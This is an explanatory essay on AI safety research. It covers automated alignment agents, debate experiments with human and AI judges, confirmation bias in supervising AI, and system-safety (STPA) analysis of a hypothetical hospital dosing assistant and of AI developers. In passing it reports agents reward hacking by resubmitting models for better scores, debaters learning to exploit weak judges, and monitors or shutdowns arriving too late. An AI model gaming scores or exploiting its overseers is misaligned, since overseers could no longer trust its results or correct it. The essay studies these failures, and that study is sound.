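The version of the Chen paper on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized" is more accurate than "reliably", because the agents could work only on failures that somebody had already noticed, defined and turned into a benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is new or very rare. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and a method may have damaged abilities they did not measure.

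The experiments may not stay fast either. Some failures might appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, so testing for them would take at least that long. Others might appear only when agents work in groups. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Chen and colleagues also didn't test the repaired models with human users, and Bean and colleagues' medical trial showed that a model's score can be far from what people achieve with it.

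The agents themselves engaged in reward hacking in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), usually by resubmitting the same model to try for a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the monitor checked for cheating only after each run, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks with no reliable score. They argue that automated research on such tasks could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to these tasks. Quick feedback is a real advantage where a good measure exists, but it also tempts researchers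 to work on whatever has a measure. None of these benchmarks measures whether a nurse has stopped reading the drafts.

### Accidents with no second chance

Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers then changed their aircraft. If an AI system permanently escaped human control or killed most of humanity, nobody could make such changes afterwards. Developers would have to find the fault in advance, without any record of similar accidents, and the obvious place to look is the model. Amodei and colleagues did not rest their case on such extreme accidents, but for many people who worry about extinction, preventing them is the main reason to work on AI safety.

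The argument shows that prevention matters more than usual, but not that it must be technical. A board, for example, can act in advance by delaying a release. The missing record hinders engineers too, since they cannot build a benchmark for a failure that nobody has imagined.

The best argument for putting engineering first is that engineers can stage some AI accidents on a small scale. Research on "AI control", for example, tests monitoring systems against models that simulate a hostile AI. Researchers can't do the same with a ten-year race between several companies. The control experiments give engineers some evidence about events that have never happened, although Bengio and colleagues caution that behaviour in experiments may not carry over to real use.

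### Necessary but not sufficient

Even if all four arguments succeed, they show only that technical work is necessary. An organisation may understand its system and still not act on what it knows. Better computer vision, for example, would not have made Uber's managers watch the recordings of their test drivers.

Bengio and colleagues largely concede the point, although Dobbe had criticised the 2025 edition of their report as too technical. Three of the ten challenges they list for managing AI risk are gaps in scientific understanding, and the others concern secrecy, markets and institutions. They write that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals, and that much of the harm falls on third parties, which weakens the incentive to prevent it. They also say that leadership and incentives affect how safety policies work in practice. Even effective technical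 safeguards do not ensure safety by themselves, they write, because developers differ in whether and how they use them.

An engineer could answer that the evidence for organisational remedies is also limited. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well AI companies' risk management works in practice, and they cite a study that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Whether the record of older industries can fill this gap is disputed.

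The stronger reply is that "first" refers to order and doesn't imply that engineering is enough. Many companies' safety policies consist of conditional promises, such as a promise to add safeguards if a test shows that a model could help novices make biological weapons. If the test misses that ability, the promise never takes effect, and even a conscientious safety committee will approve the model. On this view, governing the most capable models depends on measurements that only technical research can supply.

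That reply is convincing for dangers that nobody can yet detect, but not for the Uber crash or a ward with too few nurses, where people already knew, or could easily have found out, what was wrong. It also does not justify postponing the study of organisations, because a company that gets a bad test result the week before a launch still has to decide whether to go ahead.

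## The case for experiments on the people who supervise AI

Better training methods will not help much if the people who judge the results make systematic errors, as raters do when they prefer answers that flatter them. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019), both then at OpenAI, concluded that part of the uncertainty about any method that learns from human judgements is uncertainty about people, which only experiments with people can reduce.

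### Learning from fallible judges

Irving and Askell argue that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers have to learn them from examples. Developers ask people many questions about which of two actions or answers is better. They train one model to predict the replies, and then train the AI system to do what that model predicts people would prefer. If people always answered correctly, the only remaining doubts would be about the machine learning.

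People who supervise AI have biases and lack expert knowledge, and some questions take longer to work out than the time allows. Their answers can also depend on how a question is worded. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also called *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), gives an example: people's judgments of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question contains the word "morally". The wording therefore affects what the AI system learns. Improving the algorithm can't settle which procedure gets the best answers from people, because that is a question about psychology.

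Irving and Askell use "the best answer" to mean roughly the answer a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and no biases, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They warn that real people may not have a perfectly rational core under their errors. They see this as another reason to find out how actual people respond to each training method.

Irving and Askell wanted psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists and political scientists to work with them, because they did not think a background in machine learning was enough to design careful experiments on human judgement.

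### Debate as a test case

Irving and Askell applied the argument to debate, a training method that Irving had proposed with two colleagues in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system. The hypothesis is that systems arguing as convincingly as they can will produce true and useful answers, because a system that lies faces an equally knowledgeable opponent that is rewarded for exposing the lie. The judge has to follow the arguments but not come up with them. In the hospital example, one system might defend the standard antibiotic dose, and the other would point to the kidney result that rules it out.

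Whether debate works then depends on the judge. Debate could correct a judge who gives up a bias once somebody points it out. But a judge who likes to hear the bias confirmed would reward whichever debater confirmed it, and training would make the debaters better at flattery. Irving and Askell therefore conjectured that debate improves on the judge's own reasoning if the judge's ability is above some threshold, and amplifies the judge's errors if it is below. They called this only an intuition, and noted that the threshold might differ widely from question to question.

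Something similar happens when judges vote, as the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges each independently reach the right answer with probability 0.6, their majority vote is right with probability 0.648. If each is right with probability 0.4, the figure falls to 0.352. Voting therefore improves accuracy when the judges do better than chance and reduces it when they do worse.

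In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the AI debaters. Social scientists could then start at once, without any machine learning. In their prototype, two players look at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. One tells the truth and the other lies. They can draw rectangles on the image to show the judge which part they mean, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel.

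In the published example, the picture shows a puppy in front of some bricks. The honest player says that it is a dog and marks a long, floppy ear. The liar marks part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. The honest player answers that if the ear sloped that way, part of the head would be where there are only bricks. The liar then has to claim that the animal is behind the bricks. The honest player replies that this would put an edge inside a certain small rectangle, but the rectangle is all one colour. The liar resigns. Each lie commits the liar to a claim about a smaller part of the picture, so by the end the judge could almost settle the matter by checking one pixel.

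The honest player won most of these informal games, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result because a judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, a test that a human liar would struggle with but an AI system might not. They also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, the judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest expert never noticed. They let the judge ask questions in the next debate.

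### From stories to vaccines and aircraft

The first proper experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and found that the arguments didn't help. They added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The judges, the best 16 of 32 people in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement and limited access to the story. They chose correctly 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% without any, a difference that could easily be chance.

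In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they could not read, so the judges had to depend on the debaters, who could show them short quotations. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser.

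Michael and colleagues also made the judges' time cost something. A judge who ended with probability p on the correct answer, after choosing t times to continue, scored

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

The penalty for another round was about as large as the reward a judge gained by raising their confidence in the correct answer from 80% to 83%. In a third of the mistakes, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or just after changing sides. A supervisor with other approvals waiting has the same reason to stop early.

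When GPT-4 played the debaters, debate did no better than a single adviser. Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for the difference to appear. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) supported that suspicion in tests with AI judges, who became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive.

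More recent experiments have used AI debaters and judges who already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether factual claims were true. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources and answering the judge's questions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was about 15 points higher with debate than with one adviser. Among sceptics the advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2), so the study is weaker evidence that debate helps people who distrust the consensus.

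In the largest and newest of these experiments, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the subject, for example that no supersonic aircraft had ever existed. In the basic set-up, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). With a single adviser instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

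This confirms that people can change their minds in the right direction, but it overstates how well debate worked. The debate group started ten points lower than the other group and finished nine points higher, and with roughly 100 people in each group, a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. An overseer who is right 57.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, is also a weak safeguard. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment did far better, perhaps because they saw genuine quotations from the story, whereas Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden text to quote from.

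Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate verdicts from the same judges. The first was to combine the verdicts by voting, with more weight given to confident judges. Accuracy under this method rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, and letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve it further. The second was to keep only the verdicts of judges who were at least 85% confident, which were right 75% of the time. But this meant discarding nearly three quarters of the verdicts, and a hospital could not leave that many of its drug orders undecided.

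The results for AI judges are evidence against a single threshold of ability above which judges benefit from debate. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading the debates, while GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, as one would expect if there were a threshold. But Claude Sonnet 4, which is much more capable than Gemma, fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that could be chance (p = .068). The human judges started with less knowledge than any of these models and still improved. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. Even that is hard to reconcile with the human results, since the gap was presumably widest for people.

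Rahman and colleagues' AI judges, instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, were more accurate than real people (78.5% compared with 70.1%). There are still reasons to use human judges. Someone would have to check the AI judges, which had also probably been trained on many of the facts, as Carro and colleagues say of their own. That training would not help with a question nobody has answered yet.

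A more serious doubt is that Carro and colleagues' debaters were instructed to argue but not trained to win debates. Irving and Askell's hypothesis is about debaters who play as well as possible, and their main worry was that a method would pass an experiment and later fail. According to Carro and colleagues, one recent study found that debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit its weaknesses, while another found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback. The evidence so far shows that debate can help people judge fairly cooperative models, but there is much less evidence about models that have practised misleading them.

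### Checking a system that is usually right

Few supervisors today hear both sides. They are more like the nurse, who sees one draft and knows that the drafts are usually fine. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this situation with 192 people. Each person answered four difficult questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They answered first alone, then with help from a 2023 OpenAI model that they knew was usually right. The study used questions chosen so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly.

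People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the model's help. The model alone was right 75% of the time (p = .007 for the difference), so human supervision made the answers slightly worse. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments with a similar result. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, although the review found no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

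The model's wrong answers matter most for accidents. Each of the 192 participants met one, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Careful questioning therefore corrected about one error in five. A hospital that counts the nurse's approval as an independent check could be badly overestimating its protection.

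Half the participants also read arguments for both answers before they talked to the model. The odds they gave the model's answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for the other participants. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison and found no clear benefit overall. If the result holds up, a screen that gave the nurse a reason for and a reason against each dose might prevent some accidents.

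In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Similarly, a nurse who looked up the antibiotic and found the standard adult dose would feel reassured, although she had learned nothing about this patient's kidneys.

An adviser can also talk a supervisor out of the right answer. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the judge was right at first and the single adviser then argued for the wrong answer. Judges gave up the right answer in about half of these sessions. A nurse who has the correct dose in mind could make the same mistake if the assistant fluently defends a draft with the wrong dose.

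These participants were volunteers answering quiz questions, and in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment they had about seven minutes for each. Nurses have much less time, and Recchia and colleagues cite a review which found that people rely on automation more when they have more to think about. But nurses also have information that the model lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results and concluded that this kind of advantage had probably contributed to them. They expect the advantage to shrink as models improve. It should last longer for facts that are never recorded, such as how the patient looks this evening.

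### A few jobs for quantitative scientists

*Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a computational cognitive scientist, objects that people take the title of Irving and Askell's paper to mean that AI safety needs social scientists of every kind. According to the post, the paper created jobs at a rate of perhaps "0-2 per year", for people with a doctorate in quantitative cognitive science or neuroscience who can also program. An economist with a master's degree who cannot program would find no such job. One applicant for such a job at DeepMind reported that the early interviews covered neural networks and coding, not research with people. The writer, who had run experiments with thousands of participants, did not find the work appealing either, because imitating AI experiments with human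 participants teaches you little about how people work.

This is sensible careers advice, but it proves little about the research, because the number of jobs at a few companies depends on what those companies will pay for. OpenAI planned to hire social scientists full-time and helped to organise a workshop at Stanford's behavioural-science centre. Yet *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, still describes cognitive science as having had a limited role in how companies develop the most capable systems. The proposed workshop would invite anthropologists, linguists and philosophers as well as experimenters, and tell them about funding from the UK's AI Security Institute.

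Researchers also do not need a job at an AI company to do this work. Most of Carro's team work at universities and public research institutes, and they found their participants on a recruitment website. The post's objection is stronger against the wider hope that Irving and Askell's programme would bring every social science into the field. The programme's experiments need people who can design trials and analyse quantitative data, and offer little to a sociologist who studies organisations.

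### The judge's employer

Irving and Askell mostly treat people as a source of training data. They say they consider only one person's values because the problem is hard enough for one person. The judge in their experiments has no manager, no quota and no colleagues who have stopped checking. An experiment could have shown Uber that people stop paying attention to a car that usually drives itself, but Uber's managers could already have seen that in their recordings.

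In the original paper, Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very advanced system might take tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions, with judges reviewing each other and the better ones getting more weight. Any operation of that size would have targets, pay scales and supervisors, all of which could affect the judgements, but Irving and Askell discuss it as a problem of recruitment and training.

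In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, take a broader view. They point out that human judgement enters at every stage, from choosing the training data to overseeing the finished system, and that AI systems lack the norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate to people. They list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. A psychologist would recognise all five, none of which concerns how a company is run.

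An experimenter can reply that many organisational choices are easy to test. Researchers could randomly assign supervisors to different quotas, time limits or rules for reporting errors, much as Carro and colleagues compared voting with discussion. Managers would then have less need to guess. Such an experiment could show how many drafts a nurse can check properly in an hour, but finding out why the hospital gives her more than that would require studying the hospital.

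## The case for analysing the whole system

Researchers who want to know why a hospital gives its nurses too many drafts to check have to study the hospital, but they can study it together with its AI assistant. System safety, Nancy Leveson's field, covers the software, the nurse, the managers and the regulator in a single analysis. Its methods come from engineering, but they treat staffing decisions as well as software faults as possible causes of an accident.

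### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

People easily confuse safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, whereas a system is safe if it does not cause losses that people find unacceptable. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the difference with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Those sensors normally also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. An engineer who checked each part against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

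A system can be safe even if some of its parts are unreliable. Roel Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* gives the example of weather forecasts in aviation. The forecasts are often wrong, but aviation copes because forecasters correct them with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into components, estimates how likely each is to fail, and combines the results. Leveson and Thomas accept that this worked well for older electromechanical machines, whose parts behaved in the system much as they did when tested separately. It works badly when software and people keep reacting to each other. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft stops, so the pilots braked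 harder and longer than they needed to. The university could have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots, but the best remedy was to correct the software.

System safety therefore treats accidents as failures of control. A controller (a person, program or organisation) acts on a process and receives feedback about the result, as air traffic control does when it keeps aircraft apart. Engineers can build control into the design, for example with an interlock that makes a dangerous action impossible. Maintenance procedures are a form of control during operation, and so are regulation, insurance and a company's culture.

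Control also has to last. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. One is that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. Operators depart from official procedures, often for sensible reasons, and the designers' idea of how people use the system goes out of date. Audits, accident investigations and reporting systems can reveal the drift, but staff will not report problems if they expect punishment or nobody ever acts on the reports.

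According to Dobbe, a controller needs four things: a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe the process, and an accurate model of how the process works. He cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a case where these were missing. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, relying partly on a risk classification system. The system used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family.

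### Working through the hospital case

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns these ideas into a procedure with four steps. The hospital's wrong antibiotic dose can serve as the example.

The first step is to list the losses, which are outcomes that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. The hospital might list two: a medicine injures a patient, or a patient is harmed by not getting a medicine. It needs the second because it could prevent every wrong dose by approving no orders at all.

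The analysts then identify the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A chemical plant that is releasing toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind happens to blow the gas away from the town. The hospital might name three hazards:

- A patient has an active order for a dose that does not suit the patient's present condition.
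- A patient who needs a medicine has no active order for it.
- The hospital is using the assistant in conditions for which nobody has shown that it works.

Leveson and Thomas warn against naming components when stating hazards. "The model drafts a wrong dose" would be a poor hazard because it would encourage the analysts to overlook wrong doses with other causes, such as a late laboratory result. The analysts then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "every active order must suit the patient's present condition". They add a further constraint in case the first one fails, for example that somebody must detect an unsuitable order before the patient receives the drug.

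The analysts also have to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise them to include whatever the designers can at least partly control. The hospital can control its staffing and what it buys, but not how fast a patient's kidneys fail or the regulator. Dobbe would include the regulator anyway, because designers never control all the conditions for an accident and the analysis should show who is responsible for the rest.

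The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback they get.

| Controller | Controls | Main actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Vendor and hospital | Approves or suspends the product | Reports of harm to patients |
| Hospital managers | Ward | Set staffing and checking rules | Workload figures, incident reports |
| Procurement office | Vendor | Negotiates the contract, accepts updates | Vendor's test results |
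| Vendor | Assistant | Releases updates, sets dose limits | Error logs |
| Assistant | Draft order | Writes the draft | Patient's record |
| Nurse | Active order | Approves, changes or rejects the draft | The draft, the record, the patient |

This table already shows a gap in reporting. A nurse who corrects a bad draft prevents the harm, so a regulator that hears only about harm never learns of the mistake. The assistant could draft wrong doses every day, and the regulator would have no reason to act until a nurse missed one.

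In the third step, the analysts go through the control actions and ask how each could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways: a controller does not give a command that safety requires, gives an unsafe one, gives a potentially safe one too early or too late, or stops it too soon or applies it for too long. Here are four of the hospital's control actions:

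| Action | Not taken | Taken unsafely | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse rejects a draft | A wrong dose goes through | She rejects a correct dose, and the patient goes untreated | She rejects it after the patient has had the first dose | She holds the order all night while waiting for a doctor |
| Managers add staff for checking | Drafts increase but staffing doesn't | They take the extra nurses from intensive care | The nurses arrive after a backlog has built up | They leave after a trial month, though the workload is the same |
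| Procurement office demands a retest after an update | The update goes live untested | It accepts a test on patients unlike the hospital's own | The test follows weeks of use | Retesting stops after the first year |
| Regulator suspends the assistant | Wards keep using a faulty product | Wards lose it overnight with no other way to order drugs | The suspension comes months after the first reports | It ends before the vendor has shown that the repair works |

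The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. Suppose the nurse fails to reject the wrong dose. Dobbe's four conditions suggest where to look for reasons:

- Her goal may be wrong. The ward's rules tell her to clear drafts within ten minutes and do not mention kidney results.
- She may be unable to act. If she rejects a draft, a doctor has to write a new order, and at night that can take an hour.
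- She may be unable to see the problem. The screen shows a kidney result but not when the laboratory took it, so she cannot tell that it is old.
- Her model of the assistant may be out of date. She believes it checks kidney function, as it did before the last update.

Each of these reasons resulted from somebody else's decision. The screen doesn't show the time of the result because the procurement office never asked for it. Nobody told the nurse about the update because the contract lets the vendor change the model without notice. The ward is short of nurses because the managers believed the vendor's estimate of how much time the assistant would save.

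Analysts using STPA also look for ways a safe action might fail to take effect. For example, the nurse might reject the draft after the pharmacy's computer has copied it, so the pharmacy sends the wrong dose anyway. This last step is hard for beginners. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal structure for the scenarios, partly to help people who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

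A typical benchmark would give the assistant complete patient records and compare its doses with the right answers. It would expose a model that ignores kidney results and, if rerun after the update, the missing check. It would not reveal the undated result on the screen, the shortage of nurses, the terms of the contract, the pharmacy's copy of the order or the regulator's lack of information. Some of these findings could improve the benchmark. Once analysts notice that laboratory results arrive late, engineers can add out-of-date records to the test and see whether the assistant asks for a newer result. But STPA cannot show how often the assistant gets a dose wrong, which the hospital needs to know before deciding how much checking to pay for.

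### The 2016 problems in real products

The hospital example is hypothetical, so whoever describes it also chooses its faults. Raji and Dobbe instead took three of the five technical problems that Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016, found real deployed products that seemed to fit each description, and asked what the description left out.

The example for safe exploration is self-driving cars, which companies test on public roads to collect data. The term fits well because the cars gather experience where mistakes can kill people. Engineers use another term, "safe interruptibility", for designs that let a person stop a system. The Tesla in the Florida crash had this property, but its driver was relying on the automation and did not step in. The Uber crash resembles a technical problem called absent supervision, although Uber had a way to supervise its drivers and seldom used it.

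Raji and Dobbe's main example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest exposed subscribers' private viewing records, and some of them sued. The robot broke the vase because of an oversight by its designer, whereas the harm at Netflix came from a decision about how to improve the product. That decision benefited the company but hurt its subscribers. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the technical account assumes a benevolent designer and leaves out differences in power. This is a fair criticism, but the example doesn't fit the idea of an AI accident well, because the harm did not depend on anything the recommendation system did.

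"Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" uses IBM Watson's cancer adviser as its example of scalable oversight, the problem of judging a system's work when proper checks take too much time or money. A cancer centre in Houston invested $62 million in the adviser over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patients' records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug for tumours with a certain genetic mutation, based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for treating lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project ended without any doctor trusting the tool enough to use it on a real patient.

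Watson's failure to adapt looks more like another of the 2016 problems, unfamiliar inputs, which Raji and Dobbe did not discuss. The failure was also not an accident, since no patient received treatment on Watson's advice. The doctors' refusal to use Watson worked as a safety control, and a purely technical description of the system would leave that out as well.

Raji and Dobbe accept that the technical vocabulary captures a range of real problems, but they say it misses mistakes in building and maintaining systems, the interests of people outside the design team, and whether anyone uses the safety features. Their handful of cases, chosen because they seemed to fit, is enough to show that a list of technical problems is an incomplete account of accidents, but not how common these omissions are. Raji and Dobbe claim only that the list is incomplete, and they call their work an initial investigation.

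### Is safe general-purpose AI a contradiction?

In 2025 Dobbe made the same criticism of the *International AI Safety Report*. Its glossary defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". He argues that this definition mostly describes the model's reliability and leaves out what happens to its outputs afterwards, though he concedes that the glossary's examples, which include costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings, suggest a wider view. He also complains that engineers and social scientists tend to study either the technical or the social side of a system and neglect how the two interact. He thinks the European Union repeated this mistake when it assigned technical and non-technical measures to separate working groups on its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

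To show that a reliable component can be dangerous, he describes people using accurate facial recognition to persecute a minority. That is misuse, and the harm is intended, so the Mars Polar Lander is a better example.

Dobbe's second criticism is that general-purpose AI suffers from what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but software has no such limit, so developers keep adding functions until nobody understands the whole. When something goes wrong, a company under competitive pressure adds another layer of software instead of revisiting the design. Leveson traced nearly all serious software-related accidents over two decades to flawed requirements, not coding errors. The risk grows when the programmers are far removed from the people who know the work. In the hospital case, the people who trained the model may never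 have spoken to a nurse. Dobbe thinks large generative models are the extreme case, because even their developers cannot explain how the models work, and other companies then build products on top of them.

Dobbe concludes from this that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. In a weak sense, this could mean that nobody can call a model safe without saying what it is for. That follows from treating safety as a system property, but it applies just as much to a simple kidney-dose calculator, so it is not an objection to general-purpose AI in particular. The claim could also mean, more strongly, that a system containing a general-purpose model cannot be safe. This is hard to reconcile with Dobbe's own point about weather forecasts. If a safe system can contain an unreliable part, it can contain an unreliable language model, as long as the rest of the system keeps the model's mistakes from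 reaching patients. For example, the hospital could install a simple program that blocks any order above the limit for the patient's latest kidney result, whatever the assistant drafts.

Dobbe could answer that the hospital is then no longer using the model for general purposes, and that the restrictions make the ward safe. His text is more cautious than his slogan. Asked whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, he answers "In some ways, yes", and his advice to consider simpler systems for safety-critical work is reasonable. A hospital that needs help only with antibiotic doses has little reason to buy a general-purpose system, since the extra abilities make it harder to test.

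### Uses that nobody can list

The slogan raises a difficulty for system safety. STPA begins with a particular system and the losses it might cause. If hazards depend on how a system is used, analysts have no obvious place to start with a chatbot, which people can use for medical questions, legal advice or controlling other software. A method that can't be applied to the most widely used AI systems would be a poor basis for research on AI accidents.

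The simplest reply is to analyse one deployment at a time, so that the hospital does not have to know what everyone else does with the model. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) found that the steps of STPA applied readily to three real AI systems. They also wrote a guideline for other analysts and tried it out with graduate students. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. The hazards include a call to the model that the tool never logs and a report that it emails while errors remain unresolved. These faults are in the software around the model, so switching to a better model would not fix them.

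This reply works for organisations that control how people use the system. It works less well for someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain, with no nurse to check the answer and no procurement office to demand a retest. Only the vendor can analyse that kind of use, and there are too many uses for it to examine them all. It could start with the most common and the most dangerous.

Another reply is to analyse the company that develops the model. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites an application of STPA to the whole AI development process. His own analysis covers an AI agent that helps with research inside a company, and the causes he found ranged from a software bug to business goals that conflicted with security. He notes that developers' published safety policies mention workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic method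 for finding hazards.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, took this furthest. They used public documents to construct a typical AI company whose engineers work with an AI coding agent, and assumed it already had monitoring, human review and restrictions on the agent. The three controllers in their STPA are a safety and security team, a software engineer, and the agent, which changes the company's code. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the abilities of the model in use. An analyst can recognise this danger without knowing how customers will use the model.

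One unsafe action linked to that hazard is the safety team shutting down an agent too late. This can happen even when everybody follows the procedure, because an alert may wait in a queue or the team may need approval from someone else. Carlucci and colleagues note that both Anthropic and OpenAI describe reviewing their agents' work after a session ends, so a warning could arrive when the code is already in use.

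Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. They used the first to check whether published policies describe complete loops of control. The policies named somebody who could extend the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who could cut it back. The researchers note that such a person may exist without appearing in public documents. They used the second method to look for danger in the ordinary variation of everyday work. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code may check only whether the code matches the explanation. Over several months, the agent may also write many of the tests that engineers use to judge its later work, so that its biases become part of the standard.

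Analysing the developer covers dangers that arise before release and inside the company, but not those that arise on a hospital ward, where the timing of a laboratory result may matter more than anything the developer did.

A third reply is that analysts do not have to foresee every accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on safety in complex systems, accepts that engineers usually cannot predict all the ways an accident might happen, but argues that a thorough analysis of hazards can prevent whole classes of accidents. Electricians do not know what people will plug into a socket, but a fuse limits the current whatever the appliance. Similarly, an AI agent without permission to delete patient records cannot delete them, whatever task it is given. The comparison is weaker for medical advice, because the same sentence about a drug dose can help one reader and injure another, and no simple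 limit separates the two cases.

Together these replies answer the objection for many deployments and for the companies that build the models, but not for a chatbot that gives advice to anyone about anything. Dobbe's slogan is most convincing for such a chatbot, although the difficulty of listing every hazard is a reason to doubt claims that it is safe and does not prove that it is unsafe.

### Cost, judgement and evidence

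People who know STPA disagree about how much time and money it takes. Leveson and Thomas say it takes much less than older methods of hazard analysis, while *Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats cost as the main obstacle to its use. Both may be right, because AI companies would be using STPA to replace expert discussions, which take little time and money, rather than the older methods. Mylius answers that a company can start with the one loss it fears most. He cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that, if found early, would probably not have led to at least four major incidents. The trial concerned the reliability of Google's services, and the estimate was made in hindsight.

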